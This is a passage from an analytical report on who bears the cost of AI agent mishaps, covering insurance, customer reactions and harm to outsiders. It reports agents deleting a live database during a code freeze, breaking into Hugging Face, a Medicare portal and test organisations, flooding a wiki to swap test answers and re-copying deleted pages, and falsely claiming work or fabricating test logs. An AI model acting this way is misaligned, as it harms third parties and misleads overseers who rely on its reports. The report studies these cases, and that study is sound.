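Buyers may know more than the insurer about how careful they are. If half of them have expected losses of $400 and half $2,000, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $1,200 to break even. Some careful firms will then leave, which pushes the price up for everyone else, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once a deployer is insured, it also has less reason to keep passwords away from its agent, which is known as moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible, or by refusing to pay if the customer skipped an agreed precaution.

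Moral hazard is probably the least serious of these problems for developers. Their contracts already leave them with so little of the loss that insurance can't make them much less careful. Trout and colleagues worry more about competition between insurers. An insurer that demands an approval step can lose business to one that doesn't, just as a tool maker can.

### What insurers covered at the end of 2026

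Over 90% of insured AI risk sits in policies that don't mention AI, according to the broker Aon (cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report). The industry calls this "silent" cover. It doesn't make agents safer, because the insurer hasn't asked about the customer's agents or charged for covering them.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (Bloomberg Law) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies by mid-2026. These policies cover a business when it injures someone or damages their property. The number seems to come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes), Trades Coverage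 counted 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force. However, these records also include other types of policy, such as errors and omissions insurance, which pays for professional mistakes.

The 2,369 figure counts filing records, not insurers or affected customers. An insurer that files the same exclusion in 40 states presumably creates 40 records, and Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* says seven insurers account for over 60% of the filings. Insurers can also file an exclusion without using it. An AIG spokesman told the Journal that the company adopts the industry's standard forms automatically.

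Three of those forms matter most. Jergler (2026) writes in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Rosanes warns that a builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. The forms would have made little difference to PocketOS because, even without them, standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the forms, is considering separate exclusions for agents.

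Cyber insurance is more relevant to a deleted database or a break-in. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the UK law firm Stewarts, says AI exclusions aren't yet common in cyber policies, and that a company in Hugging Face's position may well have cover. The company whose agent did the damage has weaker cover, since its errors and omissions policy generally pays only if someone shows that the company did something wrong. The payout also depends on how the insurer counts losses. An agent might take 1,000 actions that each cost $5,000. With a $10,000 deductible, the policyholder could claim $4.99 million if these count as one event, but nothing if they count as separate events.

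CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. It cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage. Exclusions could make deployers more careful, since they would again bear the losses themselves, but only if they know their policies have changed. Rosanes notes that small contractors rely on their brokers to spot these exclusions.

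A few companies sell policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Two start-ups linked to the Lloyd's of London market, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo, also specialise in AI risk. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. According to the National Law Review, it will cover cases where an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, including misdirected payments and runaway usage charges. The policy seems designed for companies like PocketOS.

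Large developers can't buy nearly as much cover as they might need. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for AI risks and was considering using investors' money to insure itself.

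Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that insurers, possibly even the whole industry together, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that the company might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but they do match what insurers say about the market.

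These limits affect safety as well as compensation. An insurer that would pay at most $50 million has good reason to prevent mishaps, but no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds that amount. The same is true of a developer once the damage is enough to bankrupt it.

### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which has covered businesses against hacking since the late 1990s, is the closest precedent. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones, 2019) examined policies, security questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers based prices on little more than expected losses or the customer's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted prices for particular security practices, so a company that improved its security might have saved nothing on its premium. The study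 doesn't show how customers responded to the questionnaires or prices.

Insurers became stricter after ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, caused heavy losses around 2020. In interviews for *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott et al., 2023), insurers, security specialists and others said that insurers were asking for better security before offering cover. This partly supports the idea that losses make insurers demand more. But interviews can't show how much safer customers became, and businesses had many other reasons to worry about ransomware at the time.

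Marsh McLennan (2023), in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Those that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident. Insurers had come to demand multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) as standard, but it had a much weaker association with avoiding incidents and helped mainly when organisations used it everywhere. Insurers can therefore use claims data to correct their assumptions. The comparison doesn't prove that hardening caused the difference, since organisations that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too.

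None of these studies compares similar companies with and without insurance. Together they suggest that insurers can identify useful precautions and will sometimes require them, but they did so only after about two decades and a wave of expensive attacks. Lawyers often keep investigation findings secret, which limits what insurers learn from a claim.

### Testing agents instead of waiting for claims

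*Underwriting the Agent Economy* aims to avoid such a long wait. It mainly proposes that insurers test agents directly, because past claims will always be out of date. An insurer would base its price partly on how an agent performed in realistic trials and under deliberate attack, and would repeat the tests during the policy. Insurers would pool data on incidents and near misses, agree on standards and policy wording, and model what would happen if a widely used AI model failed. Before paying a large claim, they could require a technical report on the cause.

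Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for accidents costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to step in. As a precedent for cooperation, they cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. They admit that each insurer has a reason to keep its own data private and let others pay for the shared work. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would benefit from a market for this insurance.

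Xu and colleagues offer a more detailed way to set the price. Their method starts from the log of an agent's actions and scores each one by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how uncertain its outcome is, among other things. Reading a file scores zero because nobody needs to undo it. The scores give a claim probability, $p$, and the insurer's expected payment is

$$L = p \times v \times (1-\rho) \times \mathbb{E}[\min(\max(S-D,0),\,C)].$$

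Here $v$ is how far the evidence ties the loss to the agent, $\rho$ is the share the customer keeps, $S$ is the size of the loss, $D$ is the deductible and $C$ is the policy limit. Suppose $p$ is 2%, $v$ is 0.8, the customer keeps 10%, the loss is $200,000, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $100,000. The expected payment is then $1,440. If the same agent worked on a test system with nothing valuable in it, the expected payment would be close to zero.

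On simulated customers, the method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but this is less impressive because the researchers' own rules generated the losses it had to predict. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the risk score did only modestly better than chance at ranking which tasks would fail (0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Xu and colleagues say that an accurate premium only transfers a loss. In their tests on 1,000 coding logs, the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% when the score also triggered a human review or moved the agent to a safe copy of the system.

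*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a deposit. An agent's provider promises, for example, that the agent will email only people on an approved list, and sets money aside. If a user reports a breach and an independent verifier confirms it from the agent's logs, the user receives a fixed payment, even if the breach did no harm. The provider would pay for some near misses without a jury having to guess what might have happened. In tests, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, or 79.8% once the agent software kept clearer records of what the user had approved. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of the runs without a violation. However, the provider chooses the promises, so it can leave out the ones it expects to break.

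### What claims data would have to show

Trout and colleagues report that public incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, even though total incidents roughly quadrupled. The data are noisy and mix misuse with accidents. Insurance probably had little to do with the fall, since hardly anyone had a policy that priced AI risk. Still, the figures show why an insurer should count mishaps per task as well as per customer.

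Comparing insured deployers with uninsured ones wouldn't show whether insurance helps, because insurers turn away careless applicants. Renewal dates would allow a fairer test. Suppose an insurer requires an approval step in every policy that renews on or after 1 January. Customers who renewed in December won't face the rule for most of the year, and are otherwise much like those who renew in January. If the rule cuts the yearly chance of a mishap from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer would need about 4,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

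The insurer would also have to record mishaps too small to claim for, and what each agent did before anyone repaired the damage. Otherwise better backups could reduce claims even if agents deleted databases just as often. If the January group's agents also attempted fewer unauthorised deletions and payments per thousand tasks, that would be good evidence that insurance had made the agents themselves safer.

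## Whether customers leave after publicised mishaps

A tool maker that isn't legally liable for a mishap can still lose money over it if customers leave. In the earlier example, a maker that bore 20% of the losses would buy the approval step if each mishap also cost it about $22,500 in lost business. The maker earned $10,000 a year from each deployment, so losing two or three customers per mishap would be enough. But customers leave over a mishap only if they hear about it, blame the maker, find a rival that looks safer and can afford to move.

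Suppose half of the maker's 1,000 customers hear about a mishap. Of those, 60% blame the maker, 40% of the ones who blame it think a rival is safer, and 30% of that group can switch without much trouble. The share who leave is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 3.6\%,$$

or 36 customers worth $360,000 a year. That is 16 times the amount needed. But if only one mishap in 20 gets any publicity, the average loss is $18,000 per mishap, and the maker does without the step. And if every rival looks just as risky, nobody leaves at all.

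### Replit after the July 2025 deletion

Replit's AI agent builds and hosts software from plain-English instructions, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for his company, SaaStr, and posting about his progress every day. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, the agent deleted SaaStr's live database. Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

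Many people heard about the deletion. Lemkin's post had almost 2.5 million views within days, according to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. By 22 July, CodeConductor, a competitor, was using the deletion to advertise itself in *Replit AI Wiped a Production Database* (2025). Another vendor, Superblocks, was still bringing it up with business buyers a year later in *Is Replit Safe in 2026?* (2026).

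It was less clear who was to blame. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but SaaStr wonders in its account whether it was partly at fault for not realising that its test and live versions shared one database.

Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but he was back to using it four days later. Athrappully reports that Lemkin didn't expect other platforms to be much better and already knew how Replit worked. In a post reproduced by SFist (2025), Lemkin said he had just tried a leading rival and wasn't loyal to Replit or even a fan. Moving would also have been a lot of work for many other customers. Sacra's *Integrated Backend Drives Replit Retention* explains that users without technical training who leave have to recreate the storage, logins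 and deployment that Replit had been handling.

Within two days of Lemkin's post, Replit started giving apps separate development and live databases. It also improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Replit has kept the databases separate, and its documentation describes them as running on different infrastructure. Some users had been setting up their own separate databases through an outside provider since at least January 2025. As with Railway's deletion delay, publicity may have sped up a fix that quieter customers already wanted.

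Replit acted before it could have known how many customers it would lose. This is good evidence that concern for its reputation can make a company fix problems even when few customers leave, and some may have stayed because of the fixes. Lemkin himself called them "mega improvements". But separate databases limit what the agent can reach without making it more likely to obey instructions. PocketOS also kept its test system separate, but its agent found a password that worked on the live system.

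By May 2026 SaaStr had three human staff and more than 20 agents. SaaStr says one of these agents, built on Replit, sends marketing campaigns on its own. Lemkin recommends checking everything a new agent produces for the first 30 days, mainly to improve its work. Replit was a Diamond sponsor of SaaStr's 2026 conference, so he isn't a neutral witness. Still, his behaviour fits the prediction that deployers who recover from a mishap will give agents at least as much access as before.

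### What sales figures can show

Replit took in $2.8 million in all of 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Replit’s Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal, fighting Apple*. In September 2025, two months after the deletion, it reported annualised revenue of $150 million and investors valued it at $3 billion, according to ABC Money's *Series D Funding Rockets Replit To $9B In Six Months* (2026). The valuation had tripled by March 2026. The business directory Komo puts annualised revenue at $525 million in April, and Sacra's *Replit passes $500M/year* estimates it at more than $500 million.

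Replit also expected customers to be willing to delegate more. In November 2026 it launched Missions, in which a swarm of agents pursues a broad goal, such as winning a company's first ten paying enterprise customers, within a budget and boundaries the user sets (Replit, 2026).

The deletion may still have cost Replit revenue. The revenue figures imply growth of about 20% a month between September and April. If Replit would otherwise have grown by 22% a month, it would have reached about $600 million, so the deletion could have cost it more than $75 million a year without anyone noticing. Demand for vibe coding was rising so fast that Replit could have lost many customers and replaced them with new ones who had never heard of the deletion.

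It is even harder to tell how the PocketOS deletion affected Cursor. Cursor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in early 2026, with 60% coming from large companies, according to Blasting News' *Replit, Masad e il pivot da un miliardo* (2026). That figure predates the deletion in late April, so it doesn't show how customers reacted. TechCrunch mentioned reports in May that SpaceX was in talks to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and SpaceX later bought the company. The publicity evidently didn't deter SpaceX, but SpaceX was paying for years of expected growth, which an incident at one customer would hardly affect.

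A slowdown in growth after an incident is just as ambiguous as continued growth. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which thezvi gives as a 45% rise on the second. These figures imply that revenue grew by roughly 150% in the second quarter, so growth slowed sharply just as the break-ins became public. But thezvi attributes the slowdown to users liking Anthropic's models less than rival ones and to concerns about data retention, and mentions claims that summer is a slow season.

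He also says Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. If customers were punishing developers for unsafe agents, OpenAI should have suffered too.

Replit was choosing between these two developers at the time. It had relied on Anthropic's Claude models for its core services, and in August, within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, it announced a partnership with OpenAI. Masad said OpenAI's models now did better in tests, according to Elbadil, an Arabic news site, although an unnamed source denied that Replit had dropped Anthropic. Masad also insisted on a safe environment for agents, with error recovery and network isolation. So at least one experienced buyer seems to have chosen its model on performance and treated containment as its own job. There had been break-ins at both developers, so switching would have been a poor way to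 avoid the problem.

### Evidence from data breaches

Researchers have measured the response to data breaches much more carefully. An event study compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movement. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market's movement predicts a 1% fall, researchers attribute the other 2 percentage points to the news.

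Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, found that breached companies lost 2.1% of their market value on average within two days. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found that market value fell by only about 0.6% on the day of the announcement. The loss grew the next day, then shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Each study covered fewer than 100 breaches.

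This doesn't prove that the damage was temporary. A share that typically moves 2% a day will typically move about 20% over 100 trading days. Even the average of 80 companies would be off by about two percentage points, enough to hide a lasting loss of 0.6%. Share prices also reflect expected lawsuits and repair costs, not just lost customers.

The best evidence on customers themselves comes from a single retailer. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*, compared customers whose data had leaked with those whose data hadn't. The affected customers cut their spending significantly, but they also moved from the breached sales channel to the retailer's other channels. The most loyal customers reacted least. The comparison doesn't capture spending cuts by unaffected customers who read the news, so it may understate the total loss.

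In a survey of about 2,000 American adults, Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) found that 11% of people who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company, though some probably misremembered. But for the tool maker in the example, losing even a quarter of that share of customers after each mishap would easily justify the approval step.

Agents differ from shops in ways that could push the figure up or down. A business that loses its database suffers more than a shopper who has to replace a card, but it also has more difficulty switching suppliers. It may also expect a better model within a month, which would make the failure seem less relevant.

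### When one company's failure hurts its rivals

Customers can also react to a failure by avoiding the whole industry. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, quoted by Mint, that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models weren't responsible. If customers react that way, each developer has less reason to pay for its own precautions.

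In a hypothetical industry of five equal-sized developers, each has a 10% chance per year of a serious incident, and a precaution costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. If an incident moves $5 billion of business from the developer responsible to its rivals, the precaution saves that developer an expected $250 million a year, so the developer buys it. If customers can't tell the developers apart and instead take the same $5 billion out of the industry, the developer responsible loses only a fifth of that. The precaution then saves it an expected $50 million a year, so it doesn't buy the precaution.

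That precaution would save the other four a combined $200 million a year, so they have good reason to pay for it or insist on it. Nuclear operators responded to a similar problem by inspecting one another's plants. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have taken a much weaker step, signing an agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and it is unclear how members use it. A deleted customer database would probably fall outside it. Sharing information also doesn't let any developer force a careless rival to change.

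Anthropic seems unsure how well the market rewards caution. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear but also said that "the market will reward it". Caution can also lose customers. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

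### What buyers ask for

For 2026, there is little evidence beyond anecdote on whether businesses choose agents for their safety. Lemkin's company publishes grades for how well other companies' software interfaces work with agents, based on performance, easy login, stability and documentation. An interface that let an agent delete a database and its backups with one request could score well on all four. Lemkin also attributes the rise in Twilio's annual growth from 4% to 20% partly to easier login. If he is right, customers reward suppliers for removing obstacles that sometimes stop agents from doing damage.

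The evidence that customers do leave is mostly opinion. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks agent failures could slow deployment and damage business customers' trust. Vendors who advertise against Replit presumably also think some buyers care about such failures.

Renewal records would be a much better guide than revenue. Suppose the share of customers who renew falls from 90% to 86% after a publicised mishap, and from 91% to 90% at a similar company over the same months. The mishap then lowered the renewal rate by about three percentage points. If the news also frightened the other company's customers, the true effect was larger, so researchers would also need to know how many customers stopped using agents altogether.

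An experiment could separate the effect of safety on buying decisions from the effects of everything else that changes in a year. Researchers could show purchasing managers pairs of agents that differ in price, speed and number of unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, and ask which they would buy. If managers would pay 5% more to halve the rate of unauthorised actions, a maker with 1,000 customers paying $10,000 each could earn an extra $500,000 a year, equal to the cost of the approval step. Real buyers can't make that choice until tool makers publish comparable failure rates.

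## Harm to people who never chose to use the agent

Customers who dislike an agent can stop paying for it, but a business harmed by someone else's agent doesn't have that option. Economists call such harm an externalised cost because it falls on outsiders rather than on the people who profit from the activity. In the earlier inequality, the tool maker's share of this loss is zero unless the victim gets the maker to pay.

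People harmed by an agent they never chose to use have no contract to enforce and no subscription to cancel. They may not know whose agent did the damage, or that an agent was involved at all. Even if a court would hear a claim for purely financial loss, bringing it may cost more than it is worth.

### How small losses add up

Suppose one tool maker's agents leave unwanted posts, accounts or code on 10,000 websites in a year, and each owner loses $300 worth of time removing them, for a total of $3 million. An owner must spend $1,000 to find out who was responsible and bring a claim, and has a 20% chance of winning. The claim is worth $60 on average, so nobody sues.

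A victim gains from suing only if

$$p \times \ell > k,$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning, $\ell$ is the loss and $k$ is the cost of the claim. With these numbers the loss has to exceed $5,000. If each owner lost $4,900, the total would be $49 million and suing still wouldn't pay. A $500,000 precaution that prevented 80% of the original $3 million would save the owners $2.4 million and the tool maker nothing.

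The owners could share the cost of one lawsuit. If it cost $400,000 and had the same 20% chance of success, it would be worth bringing, because the expected award would be $600,000. But if only one owner in ten realised that an agent was to blame, the expected award would fall to $60,000.

### Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also copied part of a private dataset into a public one, which may have harmed one of Hugging Face's users.

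Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff ran an open model on the company's own computers. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes doing so, too little for any of them to complain about, they lost nearly 17,000 hours in total.

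At that point neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents had carried out the attack. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, and told Hugging Face the same day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

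Hugging Face appears to have paid for its own recovery. If it had the kind of cyber policy that Stewarts describes, its insurer may have covered some of the cost, but the developer still didn't.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The computing power was meant for developers and researchers working on new defences, according to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, so it would not have reimbursed Hugging Face directly. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report of Delangue's interview with CNN, says he called the talks good. He also said that Hugging Face, with about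 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found the message the next afternoon.

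Services Australia rated the impact as low. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of some program files and settings and created a small test file, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Services Australia staff still had to confirm the flaw, search the logs and take the portal offline, and the country's digital intelligence agency joined the investigation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents.

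Taxpayers paid for this work, though OpenAI didn't cause the need for all of it. The old portal had a flaw that someone else could have found, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. A fair claim against OpenAI would cover the investigation but probably not replacing the portal.

### The three organisations in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an account of its three break-ins. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the break-ins between April and July.

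Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, according to The State of AI. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to check its records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that it then reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. An organisation whose systems a model entered in April therefore couldn't have heard about it from Anthropic for at least 82 days. If it hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, it had no reason during that time to change its passwords or seek compensation.

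### Volunteers who clean up after agents

DSEwiki is a dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Willison's timeline begins in May 2026, when agents started posting lists of links there. A moderator noticed the lists and removed them on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. They were using the site to swap answers to test questions, according to Khaleej Times' *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026). When the moderator deleted their pages, they made backup copies elsewhere, according to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026). That article puts the total at more than 15,000 edits.

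If the moderator needed one minute to undo each edit, the job would take 250 hours, or $7,500 of work at $30 an hour. With a 20% chance of winning, a claim would be worth $1,500, which would cover little of the cost of suing a company on another continent. The moderator is also probably a volunteer, who would have no lost wages to claim.

It was also uncertain whom to sue. Researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale attributed the agents to OpenAI based on user names and network traffic, but TechSpot cautions that nobody has independently confirmed this. ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before Nightingale published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents.

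Volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use and offer to improve, face the same kind of harm. An agent might take one minute to write a proposed change that a maintainer needs half an hour to check. If agents sent a project 20 such changes a week and 19 were useless, the maintainer would waste nine and a half hours, while the agents' users paid for 20 minutes of computing. The maintainer could refuse all changes from strangers, but that would also turn away people who might have become useful contributors.

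| Victim | Damage | Time until the developer told it | Who cleaned up | Compensation reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and private code; rebuilt servers | 9 days | Its staff and outside specialists | None |
| Services Australia | Access to internal files; portal taken offline | 83 days | Its staff and other agencies | None |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Unauthorised access to their systems | At least 82 days for the earliest | Presumably the organisations | None |
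| DSEwiki | More than 15,000 unwanted edits | No notice reported | A moderator | None |

Companies often keep settlements confidential, so a developer may have paid one of these victims without anyone reporting it.

### Victims with the power to hit back

Harming outsiders can have consequences for a developer even if it pays them nothing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible, which may well have cost it more than the clean-up cost Hugging Face. It published a 37-page post-mortem on the same day that the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI had requested their analysis and limited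 it to the events of one week. The break-in also led to the nonprofit's lawsuit.

The Medicare breach did very little damage, but it affected a government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. According to Information Age, the incident has given his government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

Publicity about one victim can also help others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review begun after the Hugging Face break-in, and the disclosure of that break-in also led to Anthropic's review. Had the victim been less prominent than Hugging Face, Services Australia and at least two of the organisations in Anthropic's tests might never have learned what had happened to them. This is good evidence against the claim that developers can ignore harm to third parties.

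Outside researchers, not OpenAI, made the DSEwiki incident public. Within days they had linked agents to 12 more websites, according to Fortune (2026). *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes volunteers still finding new ones. The owner of an abandoned website may not find out about an incident unless a volunteer happens to look.

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect and analyse the attack because it had the staff and computers to do so. In September, Nvidia announced plans to buy it for $12.9 billion, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that the company had computing power to spare after a hack, and asked what smaller victims were supposed to do. Another replied that smaller victims could run the same open model on four small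 machines at modest cost. That would help a small company with a capable engineer, but not a volunteer moderator or a car rental firm.

People harmed indirectly have even less power. The travellers in the PocketOS case probably did not know that an agent had caused their bookings to go missing, so they could complain only to the rental firm, which had done nothing wrong.

### What records of compensation would show

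Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company's prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. The omission isn't surprising, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors, but Chakravorti wants a second document for the public. He has also compiled a register of AI risks that identifies who bore the harm. Its 103 entries range from fraud-detection algorithms to the trauma of people who label toxic content, so it can't show how much of the harm from agents their developers pay for.

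To measure how much of their losses victims recover, someone would have to record each victim's losses, including staff hours, and any payment from the developer or an insurer. The record should also show when each payment was made and when the case reached the news, because if developers paid only after news coverage, they would have a reason to avoid publicity as well as harm.

The records would also have to show which victims were repaid, because a tool maker that repays only some victims may protect only those. Suppose agents do $10 million of damage to outsiders in a year. One large platform loses $4 million, and 1,000 small victims lose $6,000 each. If the tool maker repays only the platform, it bears 40% of the losses, which is above the 31% threshold in the earlier example and seems enough to make it buy the approval step. But it could instead block its agents from contacting large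 platforms, which might cost only $50,000. It would then have nothing to repay, and the small victims would still lose $6 million a year.

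## Failures that are never seen or shared

Nobody can compensate a victim or fix the agent that did the damage without knowing that an agent was responsible. The people who could change an agent never learn about many of its mishaps, including some that cost the deployer money.

### What the developer can't see

In the PocketOS case, Anthropic's model produced the command that deleted the volume, but the database was on Railway's servers. A model developer that saw such a command might take it for routine tidying, and often it won't see the command at all. Some business contracts stop the developer from keeping a customer's prompts and the model's replies, so the developer may have no record by the time someone notices the damage. Other companies run agents inside a private cloud account and keep the logs there. If a company uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the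 developer may not even know that the company is using it.

The developer then depends on users to report failures, but users often have reasons not to. Someone who gave an agent a production password may decide that the loss was their own fault. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, says that many organisations are reluctant to disclose leaked passwords. When an agent gives itself extra permissions and nothing visibly breaks, they may quietly reverse the change. Even willing users can struggle to report a failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that some model developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms didn't always include a question about what harm had occurred.

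Some users don't notice an agent's failure for months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail this way, producing plausible but wrong results instead of crashing.

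An agent's own report can also hide the failure. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues that users had posted on the public GitHub pages of AI models and coding tools. They used three language models to narrow these down to 789, then confirmed 547 safety failures by hand, all of which a user had caught. In 86 of them the agent claimed to have done something without any evidence that it had, and in 53 it made up evidence, such as a test log. One user told Claude not to modify any existing code, but Claude changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely said it had undone the change.

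### Why one deployer's record isn't enough

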